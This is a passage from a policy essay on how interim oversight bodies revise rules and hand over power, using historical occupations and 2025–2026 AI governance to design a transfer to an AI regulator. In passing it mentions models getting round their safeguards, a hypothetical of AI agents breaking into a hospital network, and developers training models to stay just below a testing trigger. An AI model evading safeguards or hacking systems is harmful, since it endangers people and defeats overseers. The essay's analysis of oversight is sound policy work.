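|---|---|---|
| Economic recovery | No steps towards it, apart from limited exceptions | Encourage Germans to rebuild a self-supporting economy |
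| Living standards | No higher than in any neighbouring Allied country | Germans may work towards higher standards after reparations |
| Main aim | Stop Germany from threatening peace again | Keep Germany disarmed, but also make Europe stable and prosperous |
| Purge of Nazis | Detailed rules on whom to dismiss | No detailed rules |

The first directive, the *Directive to Commander in Chief of United States Forces of Occupation* (1945), allowed for its own revision. The Joint Chiefs wrote that it was "not intended to be an ultimate statement of policies" and told the commander to keep surveying conditions in his zone so that Washington could decide what to change.

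Evidence against the economic rules came within months. The Governmental Affairs Institute's *Study of Policy Guidance Provided for US Military Government in Germany, WWII*, which the Army commissioned, traces the change through cables and drafts. In October 1945 industry specialists in the military government concluded that Germany's neighbours needed its economy to recover quickly. That same month the War Department noticed that officers had orders to produce as much food and coal as possible but weren't supposed to revive the rest of the economy, which farms and mines depended on.

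President Truman had sent Byron Price, the wartime head of press censorship, to look at relations between Germans and the occupation forces. Price reported in November that JCS 1067 had been written without any knowledge of actual conditions. He thought its 72 pages, including appendices, could be cut to a few hundred words of general principles. General Lucius Clay, who ran the military government from day to day, at first defended the directive as "workable". About a week later he asked for 20 amendments, including one to delete the ban on economic rehabilitation.

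Washington kept the ban but let officials work around it. In December 1945 the State Department said the directive's "disease and unrest" limit still applied, but also told Clay to plan for restarting industry, beginning with the factories that produced the most value for the least coal. It also wanted extra imports to help revive German exports and reduce the occupying powers' costs. According to the *Military government weekly information bulletin* (1947), published by the American forces' headquarters in Europe (USFET), officers had in substance already put the new directive's aims into practice by July 1947.

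Officials began the formal revision in September 1946 but suspended it that December to see whether the Allied foreign ministers could agree on Germany at a conference in Moscow. In their draft of 11 April 1947, they still preferred agreement among all four occupying powers. But the conference ended in deadlock, and Secretary of State George Marshall told Clay to strengthen the economic merger of the American and British zones and raise the limits on their industry. In the May drafts, agreement with the Soviet Union was only a minor concern.

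Money also mattered. That November, Marshall said that American taxpayers were contributing hundreds of millions of dollars a year to the US zone, while German industry was producing less than half as much as before the war.

The Cold War can't be the whole explanation, since Clay's specialists had made the case for recovery 18 months before the Moscow deadlock, but it probably does explain why Washington finally acted. The study makes the stronger claim that the Soviet Union had conclusively shown it had no interest in European recovery, but it was written for the US Army in the 1950s and relied on American files.

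The change to the economic rules passes all three tests fairly well. Evidence had accumulated, officials wrote down their reasons, and the requests came from the occupation's own staff and a presidential envoy rather than from German industrialists. When the French government protested against the higher industrial limits in July 1947, Marshall and his British counterpart delayed the announcement, but the US government did not intend to change the plan substantially.

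But the new directive also dropped the detailed rules on purging Nazis, which the coal shortage did not justify. Officials had already softened the purges in practice. A justified revision can include unrelated concessions, so outsiders should apply the tests to each provision separately.

### Japan and Iraq

The American change of course in Japan looks more like giving in to pressure, at least on big business. In 1945 the occupation set out to dissolve the zaibatsu, family-controlled groups such as Mitsui and Mitsubishi that dominated much of Japanese industry. A law of December 1947 let officials break up other large companies too. In February 1948 they listed 325 candidates, but they eventually split up only 11.

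Some of the pressure came from real events. Japanese production was still well below its pre-war level, the United States was paying for much of the country's food, and the communists were gaining ground in China's civil war. In October 1948 President Truman approved a policy that made economic recovery the main aim, so the reason for the change was in writing.

But officials had hardly begun to apply the 1947 law, so they had no results showing that break-ups harmed production. Supporters of the change could reply that the threat of break-ups alone discouraged investment. The third test raises more doubt, because one of the loudest critics, James Lee Kauffman, was an American lawyer who had represented US companies in Japan. *Newsweek* publicized his hostile report in the same month that the law passed. The occupation still finished dissolving the families' holding companies, so the reversal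 was only partial.

In Iraq, officials changed the timetable for ending the occupation. In September 2003 Paul Bremer published a seven-step plan under which Iraqis would write and approve a constitution and elect a government before it ended. On 15 November he and the Iraqi Governing Council, a group of politicians he had appointed, agreed to end the occupation by 30 June 2004 and leave the constitution until later.

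Grand Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani, Iraq's most influential Shia cleric, had ruled in June that only elected Iraqis could draft a constitution. Bremer therefore knew of the main objection to his plan before he published it. By November he had also learned that the council couldn't find a way round the ruling, and attacks on American troops had become much deadlier. Council members had asked for power sooner and stood to gain from it. Many commentators also suspected that President Bush wanted the occupation over before the November 2004 election, which is consistent with the timing but not proven by it.

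Sistani then objected to the regional meetings that were supposed to choose a new assembly. Officials dropped the meetings but kept the June date. They had set the deadline before they had a workable way to meet it, which left them less time to find one.

### American AI policy in 2025 and 2026

President Trump revoked President Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. Biden had used the order to get developers to test their models for safety and report on those with possible military uses. Three days later, Trump told officials to end the other measures that flowed from it. The 2024 Republican platform had promised the repeal, and Trump said the old rules held back American innovation.

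Nobody could have reviewed in a few hours how the reporting was working, so the repeal fails the first test. It was mainly a change of aims, which an elected president may make. But he could have kept the reporting going while officials reviewed it, since the burden on developers was small.

The policy changed direction again in spring 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected partners. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chair soon called an urgent meeting to warn Wall Street's chief executives about it. Within weeks, the White House was considering a formal role in checking new models before release. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, OpenAI's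 GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos by then, so officials weren't relying on one company's claims about its own product.

Axios also reports that White House officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their early plans. According to unnamed sources, the companies cooperated partly to avoid harsher measures.

On 21 May Trump cancelled the signing ceremony. He told reporters that America was ahead of China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". Twelve days later, without a ceremony, he signed the order for voluntary reviews. Some people in the industry had expected the reviews to last longer than 30 days. O'Brien says it wasn't immediately clear how much the signed text differed from the one Trump had rejected.

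Explanations for these changes vary in how well the record supports them:

| Change | What the record shows | What remains a guess |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal in January 2025 | A campaign promise and a stated wish to remove barriers | How much developers' lobbying mattered |
| Plans for reviews in spring 2026 | Officials' alarm about Mythos came shortly before | Whether they would have acted without it |
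| Postponement on 21 May | Trump's worry about losing the lead over China | Which passages he disliked, and who had spoken to him |
| Signing on 2 June | A voluntary review of up to 30 days | Whether anybody had asked for a shorter review |

*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) suggests that the turn was also caused by evidence that models had got round their safeguards and by the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. A presidential memorandum of 6 June gives some support to the dispute as a cause, because it lets the government end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against its policy. The dispute's influence is harder to see in the order of 2 June. The evidence about safeguards must come from earlier incidents, because the attack on Hugging Face happened almost six weeks after Trump signed the order.

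The spring plans pass the first test because officials learned something new from Mythos, but the postponement fails it because Trump had worried about the race with China since taking office. Without seeing both drafts, outsiders can't tell whether he corrected a mistake, gave in to somebody, or signed nearly the same text.

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". He has a point about the lost time. But Biden's officials had never finished their reporting rule, and nobody knows whether its reports would have prepared the government for Mythos.

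### The European postponement

The EU postponed its AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess borrowers. Most of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July moved them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts, the law moved the date from August 2027 to August 2028. It did not change the timetable for the separate duties on developers of general-purpose models.

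The European Commission published its reasons when it proposed the delay in November 2025. The technical standards that companies needed weren't ready, and many member states had been slow to appoint authorities to enforce the rules. Both problems had emerged since the Act passed, and outsiders could check them. But the heads of more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause in July 2025, and critics of the delay believe that their lobbying and American pressure influenced the decision more than the missing standards did. The public record doesn't show how much the companies' request mattered.

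The late standards justified some delay, but they didn't show that high-risk systems had become safer. The Commission first proposed that the duties start once standards and other support were ready, and no later than the new dates. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. That was probably wise, because companies help write the standards and could have gained time by writing them slowly.

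### Making revision orderly

Officials can make some parts of a rule firm and leave others flexible. For example, a duty to report break-ins can be hard to repeal even if the form that companies fill in changes every month. There are several ways to keep the process for changing the flexible parts honest, and each can fail.

A fixed date for review forces officials to look at complaints they might prefer to ignore. JCS 1067 required surveys but set no date for acting on them, and 19 months passed between Clay's request to lift the ban and the new directive. With a review every six months, he would have had an answer by the middle of 1946. But companies will save their lobbying for the review, and busy staff may simply reapprove the old text. A new danger may appear the week after a review ends, so the overseer needs a way to hold the next one early.

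An overseer can avoid some of this pressure by setting triggers, which settle the response in advance. It could announce that if independent testers find that a model can break into well-defended networks, every developer must submit similar models for testing. Triggers can also loosen rules, for instance by ending a test that no model has failed in two years. But a company might train its model to stay just below a trigger. An official who dislikes the consequence might also refuse to declare that a model has reached the trigger, so someone else should make that finding.

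Triggers also give false alarms. If a danger has a 5 per cent chance of being present in any year, a test that detects it 90 per cent of the time but also goes off in 10 per cent of safe years would go off in about 14 per cent of years. The danger would be real in only about a third of those. A trigger this unreliable should start a quick investigation or a short pause, but not a lasting ban.

The three tests are much easier to apply if the overseer publishes its reasons. For each change, it could state what it had learned, who had asked for the change, and what evidence would make it reconsider. Officials can still find a respectable reason after deciding, or leave out an awkward one. In May 1947 the secretaries of state, war and the navy cut a line from the draft of JCS 1779 admitting that Germans might end up with a higher standard of living than people in other countries. The Governmental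 Affairs Institute concludes that they wanted to avoid offending allies, but its study stayed secret until 1978, so the recorded reasons were of little use to the public for three decades. An AI overseer should keep its drafts and a log of its meetings with companies, and let an outside auditor read them within a year.

Emergency measures that lapse protect against panic, because officials have to justify them again once things are calmer. The 72-hour stop that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes works this way. Over longer periods, renewal can become a habit. Every year for more than two decades, American presidents of both parties have renewed the national emergency declared after the 11 September 2001 attacks. A measure can also lapse while the danger remains, and a company that knows the end date may wait for it to expire. Renewal should therefore require fresh evidence and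 the agreement of somebody who didn't issue the original order.

Companies with a real grievance also need somewhere to take it other than the White House. A separate body could hear objections, publish its findings and ask the overseer to reconsider. In 1948 the occupation authorities in Japan set up such a board, with five American members, several from business, to review the planned break-ups of companies. The board recommended dropping most of the break-ups. Its members may have been right about particular companies, but they heard the case against the policy after Washington had already lost interest in the policy.

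An AI appeals body should exclude anyone with a financial interest in a developer. An urgent order to stop a model should stay in force during the appeal, which should last a few days at most. The body should also hear appeals from people who think a decision was too weak. If only developers can appeal, it will hear complaints that rules are too strict but none from researchers who think a test misses something.

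## When does temporary authority end, and how is it handed over?

Reviews and appeals can correct an interim authority, but it must eventually end. Its founders can set an end date in advance, tie the ending to conditions, or hand over some powers early and reserve others, though each method gives someone a reason to delay.

| How authority ends | Who might exploit it | How |
|---|---|---|
| On a set date | The overseen company | It stalls until the overseer's powers run out |
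| When conditions are met | The overseer | It keeps finding a condition unmet, which preserves its powers and budget |
| In stages, with reserved powers | Either | The company behaves well until the next stage, or the overseer never gives up the last powers |

How much a company gains by stalling depends on how likely it thinks the law is to be renewed. Suppose a rule would make a developer build a $60 million monitoring system, and the developer's lawyers can delay the rule for $10 million a year. If the law has two years left, stalling until it expires costs $20 million. But if Congress renews the law, the developer must also pay for the system. Stalling saves money on average only if the chance of renewal is below two in three.

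If a temporary authority ends only when several conditions have all been met, it can stay in place even when everybody acts in good faith. If each of seven conditions independently has an 80 per cent chance of being met by a certain year, the chance that all seven are met by then is only 21 per cent. Outsiders will then find it hard to tell an honest overseer from one that wants to stay.

### Laws that expire

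Jacob Gersen, an American law professor, analysed expiry dates for laws in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). A sunset clause shifts the burden of getting new legislation through Congress from a law's opponents, who would otherwise have to repeal it, to its supporters, who have to renew it to keep it in force. The clause can also make the original law easier to pass, since opponents are conceding less.

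If any bill must get past the House, the Senate and the president, with an 80 per cent chance at each, it has about a 51 per cent chance of becoming law. A bad law without a sunset clause would therefore survive an attempt at repeal about 49 per cent of the time, and a good law with one would lapse just as often. Whether to include the clause depends on how likely the law is to be bad and on which mistake would do more harm.

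Gersen thinks legislators should generally prefer temporary laws when they respond to a newly recognised risk, because they will know more when the law comes up for renewal. Frontier AI fits that description well. He also considers the drawback that each renewal lets legislators collect favours from interest groups. AI companies could certainly afford to provide such favours.

Most agencies with a sunset clause survive it. Beginning with Colorado in 1976, many American states set dates on which agencies would close unless legislators renewed them. Common Cause, a campaign group that had promoted the idea, reported in 1982 that states had reviewed about 1,500 agencies, closed roughly one in five, changed nearly a third, and renewed the rest with few changes. By 1990 about a dozen states had given up the reviews, which took a lot of time and mostly closed minor bodies such as licensing boards.

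Congress has a similar record with the surveillance powers it granted after the September 2001 attacks. Sixteen provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act were due to expire at the end of 2005, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. These figures suggest that a developer would be unwise to count on a law lapsing. They don't prove that legislators renew out of habit, because some of the agencies and powers may have deserved to continue.

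Useful laws can also lapse by accident. In 2006 Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security interim authority to regulate security at high-risk chemical plants, then extended it repeatedly. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 for another extension, but one senator blocked a quick vote. The authority expired, and inspectors could no longer check about 3,200 sites.

### West Germany's staged handover

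The Western Allies returned authority to West Germany in stages. Under the Occupation Statute, which took effect in September 1949, the new federal government ran most domestic affairs. The Allies kept control of areas including disarmament, foreign affairs, foreign trade, the break-up of cartels and the safety of their troops. German laws took effect 21 days after the Allies received them unless the Allies objected, so the Allies could not delay a law by failing to respond.

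The statute also required the Allies to review their powers within 18 months, with the aim of giving up more of them. They finished in March 1951, about two weeks before the deadline, and allowed West Germany to have a foreign ministry. Most of the remaining controls ended in May 1955, after the French parliament rejected an earlier plan that depended on a joint European army.

The Allies kept certain emergency rights to protect their troops until West Germany passed laws serving the same purpose, which it did in 1968. Their rights over Berlin and over Germany as a whole lasted until reunification in 1990. Reserved powers can therefore last for decades, but these were narrow, and West Germany governed itself in the meantime.

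The Allies could also take back full authority if security or democratic government required it. That made early concessions less risky, because they could be reversed. But the Allies wanted West German soldiers to help defend Europe, which gave the government in Bonn a strong bargaining position. An AI company has less to offer in return for lighter oversight, unless officials come to depend on its models.

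### East Timor and Kosovo

The UN governed East Timor for less than three years before independence. For the first months, Timorese leaders had little more than an advisory council. In July 2000 they received four of the eight posts in a transitional cabinet, but they did not hold the whole cabinet until September 2001, eight months before independence. In a 2000 article, Jarat Chopra, who had resigned as the UN's head of district administration, compared the mission to a kingdom. He thought it had kept power from the people who would soon need to use it.

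The UN left in stages, keeping about 100 civilian advisers in important posts after independence and handing over policing in May 2004. Two years later, the government dismissed almost 600 soldiers who had complained of discrimination. Fighting broke out between parts of the army and police, about 150,000 people fled their homes, and the UN sent a new policing mission. Rivalries among Timorese leaders contributed heavily to the crisis, so a slower departure might not have prevented it. Still, officials would probably have been better prepared if they had run ministries for three years before independence instead of eight months.

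In 2002 the UN announced a policy of "standards before status" for Kosovo, which required progress in eight areas, including the rule of law and minority rights, before talks on Kosovo's future could start. Local politicians had to meet the standards without knowing what they would get in return. In March 2004 riots, mostly by Kosovo Albanians against Serbs and other minorities, killed 19 people. Kai Eide, a Norwegian diplomat who reviewed the policy for the UN, concluded that it lacked credibility. In 2005 he found progress on the standards uneven but recommended starting the talks anyway.

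The UN had good reasons to give up conditions that weren't working. But it reconsidered them soon after the riots, and that timing may have taught people that violence worked better than compliance. An AI overseer that dropped a condition after a company threatened to move abroad would teach other companies that threats work better than compliance. It could avoid this by reviewing its conditions on a schedule and saying at the start what a company gains from meeting each one.

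### The office in Bosnia that outlasted its closing dates

The countries that supervise Bosnia's peace agreement gave the High Representative wide powers at a meeting in Bonn in December 1997. In 2006 they planned to close his office in June 2007. They postponed the closure by a year, then in February 2008 replaced the date with five objectives and two conditions for closing it. These include dividing state property between levels of government and a favourable political assessment by the supervising countries themselves.

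Almost 19 years later, the office is still open. Christian Schmidt, a German politician and High Representative since 2021, announced his resignation on 11 May 2026. He had hoped to leave with the conditions met and the office closed, according to Karadza (2026), in *OHR potvrdio da Christian Schmidt napušta poziciju visokog predstavnika u BiH*. His American deputy, Louis Crishock, became acting High Representative on 1 July. The supervising countries wanted a permanent successor by 14 July, but Crishock still held the post in an acting capacity at the end of October, when the UN Security Council discussed his report. The report found no progress on the objectives and conditions of 2008, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa.

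The High Representative's office remains, but its powers have shrunk. The analyst Adi Ćerimagić (2026) explains in *European Western Balkans* that Crishock may use executive powers only if somebody threatens the peace agreement or an earlier High Representative's decisions, and only with the explicit political support of the supervising countries. Schmidt had used the powers much more freely.

Those countries disagree about what should happen next. The United States told the Security Council in May that the office was never meant to be permanent and that Schmidt's successor would have significantly fewer powers (European Western Balkans, *Schmidt warns of Bosnia’s “silent deconstruction”*, 2026). Britain replied the same day that the role remains essential until Bosnia meets the conditions (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Bosnia and Herzegovina’s future cannot be held hostage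 by divisive politics*, 2026). Russia wants to abolish the office immediately. Carl Bildt, the first High Representative, now says it is no longer useful after 30 years (tportal, *Schmidt potvrdio ostavku, Dodik likuje*).

The overseer's self-interest explains only part of this. Politicians in Republika Srpska, the Serb-run half of Bosnia, want the office closed but obstruct the reforms that would allow it to close. Their opponents can cite that obstruction as a reason to keep it open. When closure requires everyone's cooperation, anyone who benefits from the deadlock can prolong it.

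The office's past decisions are also disputed. Republika Srpska's government wants Bosnia to annul the laws that High Representatives imposed, unless elected legislatures adopt them without coercion, according to Mondo's *SB UN o BiH*. The supervising countries insist those laws remain valid. An interim AI overseer could prevent a dispute like this by setting its orders to lapse on a fixed date unless the permanent regulator adopts them and gives reasons.

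Christopher Geidt, a member of the House of Lords, proposed in October that Bosnia's next High Representative should be the last, with one task and a clear deadline, according to Klix.ba's *Britanski lord predlaže kako zatvoriti OHR* (2026). Giving one official the job would make someone clearly responsible if the office were still open afterwards. But a deadline would not make the country's politicians agree about state property, and the supervising countries have already missed two deadlines.

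### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The United States has also taken temporary control of powerful companies. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders and sell them to investors in guaranteed bundles. In September 2008, during the housing crash, their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), put both into conservatorship, which gave it the powers of their directors and shareholders. The FHFA set no end date but said it would end the conservatorship once it decided that the companies were safe and solvent again, which left it to judge whether its own control was still necessary.

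Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac remain under government control, although they recovered years ago. Fannie Mae has made a profit for 14 years in a row and finished 2025 with a record net worth of $109 billion, according to The MortgagePoint's *Fannie Mae Posts Lower Profit but Record Net Worth in 2025* (2026). KIOS's *Privatizing Fannie Mae is risky* (2026) reports that Congress and earlier administrations put off a sale because they disagreed about how to do it and feared damaging the housing market. The two companies support roughly 70 per cent of American home loans.

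The government has also had reasons to like the arrangement. For several years after 2012, the Treasury took almost all of the companies' profits. In 2025 the FHFA's director, Bill Pulte, dismissed many of their board members and made himself chairman of both companies. The economist Simon Johnson, one of those dismissed, calls that legally dubious, while the agency says Pulte had the authority.

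The latest attempt to end the conservatorships of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac began with talks about selling 5 to 15 per cent of their shares. In June 2026 President Trump said a sale was still possible but "not a rush" (Bloomberg, *Trump Says US Still Weighing Share Sale for Fannie, Freddie*, 2026). He had just given Pulte a second job as acting director of national intelligence. An analyst quoted in *Trump administration's plan to spin off mortgage giants Fannie and Freddie* (Delouya, 2026) doubted that anyone could end the conservatorships while spending most of his time on national security. The attempt had failed by November, according to *How the push to privatization fell apart* (Pascus, 2026).

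A conservator controls a company far more closely than an AI overseer would, but a similar dependence could still develop. If hospitals and banks start to treat a government test as a guarantee that a model is safe, officials will hesitate to stop testing or to let someone else do it. Officials should say from the first test what a pass doesn't cover.

### Two American transfers with fixed dates

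President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, and the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over the Army's Manhattan Project at the start of 1947. It received about 2,000 military personnel, 4,000 government employees and 38,000 contractor employees. Because the contracts also passed to the Commission, most people kept doing the same job for the same employer.

The handover of information went less smoothly. When the commissioners inspected the stockpile, they found very few weapon parts and no assembled bombs, which they reported to Truman in April. Secrecy had kept this from most of the people now responsible for the stockpile. The Senate also didn't confirm the commissioners until April, so they ran the American bomb programme for their first three months without knowing whether they would keep their posts.

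When Congress allowed private nuclear power in 1954, it gave the commission the added job of both promoting the industry and regulating its safety. Critics came to think the commission was too eager to promote. Congress did not separate these jobs until 1974, when it abolished the commission, gave safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and moved research and development to another agency. The Super Intelligence Force has a similar mix of aims, since Trump wants it to keep the United States ahead in AI as well as protect Americans. A new regulator shouldn't inherit the job of keeping the country ahead.

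When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, it gave the treasury secretary 60 days to choose a date for the bureau to take over work from seven existing agencies. He chose 21 July 2011. The law also kept existing rules in force and put the bureau in the place of the old agencies in pending lawsuits, so a bank could not escape a case because its regulator had changed.

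The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened on time but without a director, because Republican senators refused to confirm anyone unless Congress weakened it. Without a director, it could supervise large banks but could not use its new powers over firms such as payday lenders. President Obama appointed Richard Cordray during a disputed Senate recess in January 2012, and the Senate did not confirm him until July 2013. Opponents who cannot change the date when a new regulator receives its powers may still be able to keep its most important post empty. A law for AI should therefore name an acting head with all the regulator's powers to serve until the Senate confirms someone.

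### The nine-year sunset and the task force

ARI's plan combines its nine-year sunset clause with stages. The later years would bring reviews of particular functions and a separate study of each one by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In the meantime, checks on whether developers follow their own safety frameworks could move gradually to private verifiers:

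1. Government examiners do all the checks.
2. The government and one private verifier, which the developer chooses, both check each type of risk.
3. Two private verifiers check each type of risk. The developer chooses one and the government chooses the other.

Work would move to private verifiers only for types of risk where a named official, such as the commerce secretary, certifies that enough good verifiers exist. Checks on biological risks might therefore stay with the government long after checks on hacking had moved. The government would always do some examinations itself, so that its staff stayed skilled enough to notice bad work. It would also keep the power to investigate suspected problems and audit the verifiers. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* adds that the government must be able to act when private verifiers fail.

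This moves the incentive problem to the certifying official. A secretary who dislikes regulation could certify too early, and one who wants a larger department could refuse for years. Fixed criteria help. The GAO could also publish its own finding each year on whether verifiers had met them, and the secretary would then have to explain any difference.

A nine-year term is too long for a developer to wait out. But a law passed in March 2027 would expire in March 2036, eight months before a presidential election, when calm legislation is unlikely. Developers might still want the law renewed, because complying with ARI's federal rules would also satisfy equivalent or weaker state rules. If the law lapsed, they would have to deal with each state again.

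But ARI also calls the government's ability to examine models a permanent core capability, and that ability would lose its legal basis if the whole scheme expired. A more selective sunset would fit ARI's aims better. Technical standards could expire, forcing a review, while incident reporting, the testing staff and their records stayed in place. An accidental lapse like the one with chemical plants would then do less damage.

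The Super Intelligence Force has no plan for ending or handing over its authority. Its 120-day deadline applies only to its report. Trump's announcement set no timeline and did not indicate what authority the force would have, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. Press accounts of its charter mention no end date or successor. Representative Lori Trahan, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, objects that the initiative has no durable strategy backed by Congress.

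A president can close a task force at any time, so this one might end before anything replaces it. It could also drag on for years. Its four leaders all have other large jobs, as Pulte did, and none of them is assigned to arrange its end. The February report could resolve both problems by naming a successor and a closing date.

### A staged transfer to an AI regulator

Suppose Congress passes a law on 1 April 2027 that creates an AI regulator, with a transfer date of 1 April 2028. Until then, the Super Intelligence Force coordinates oversight, CAISSI tests models, and the commerce secretary can order a dangerous model to stop for 72 hours. A workable schedule might look like this:

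| | Before the transfer date | On 1 April 2028 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals | An independent panel opens within three months | The panel keeps every appeal it has begun | It hears appeals against the regulator too |
| Records | Each agency lists its files and copies them to the regulator | The regulator becomes the official keeper | Old agencies answer questions for a year |
| Staff | Examiners move in three groups, four months apart | The last group moves | A few former managers stay on call for six months |
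| Pending cases | Officials write a summary of each open case | Most cases move, with their deadlines unchanged | Old officials finish cases that are nearly complete |
| Emergency powers | The secretary holds them while the regulator practises | The regulator takes them over if it has passed its exercises | The secretary keeps a narrow reserve power for one year |

Appeals come first because companies will need, from the beginning, somewhere to challenge the secretary's orders. Keeping the same panel throughout also stops a developer from arguing its case twice, once before each authority.

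The records need to show who made each decision and why, so a complete list of files is not enough. The regulator could test them by giving ten closed cases to an employee who had worked on none of them and asking her to reconstruct the decisions and the reasons for them. If she can do this for only six, the outgoing officials need to fill the gaps before they leave. Companies handed over many of these files in confidence under voluntary agreements, so the law must let agencies share them with the regulator and hold it to the same confidentiality.

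Informal requests may not be in any file. According to ARI, the administration asked OpenAI in June to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. Officials should write down every such request that is still active, with its reasons. Any request that the regulator hasn't adopted as a formal order within 60 days should lapse.

Staff have to move gradually because the old bodies still have work to do. If 20 of CAISSI's 30 examiners left in the first month, it could hardly test the models released during the rest of the year. Moving ten at a time leaves 20 in place after the first move and ten after the second, while the regulator hires its own. Examiners should keep their pay and ethics restrictions when they move. Otherwise, some might use the move to join a developer they had just assessed.

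Suppose 12 cases are open on the transfer date. Three are within 30 days of a decision, so the officials who know them finish them, using powers the law extends for that purpose. The other nine go to the regulator. Deadlines carry over, so a developer that has used 30 of its 45 days to repair a monitoring system has 15 left. Otherwise, every company under investigation would have a reason to slow down as the transfer date approached.

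Only one body should hold emergency powers at a time. Before the transfer, the GAO watches the regulator handle two surprise exercises. If the regulator fails, the secretary keeps the powers for one further period of six months. The powers then pass to the regulator even if it isn't ready, and it must publish what it still can't do. Outside assessment and a final date together make it harder for the secretary to keep finding the regulator unready.

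The hardest moment is the night of the transfer. If a developer's agents break into a hospital network at 10 p.m. on 31 March and the secretary orders the model stopped, that order becomes the regulator's at midnight. The time limit on the order doesn't restart, so the regulator has 70 hours left to ask a court for an extension. The same examiners should work on the case through the night, even if their formal employer changes, and the company should have one telephone number that works before and after midnight.

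The secretary's reserve power would apply only if the regulator's head and deputy were both unavailable or had a conflict of interest. Officials should also agree not to use export controls to get around the regulator when it declines to act, and the law should require them to tell the appeals panel if they do. The task force would close six months after the transfer. One official with no other duties should be responsible for closing it and should report to Congress every month until then.
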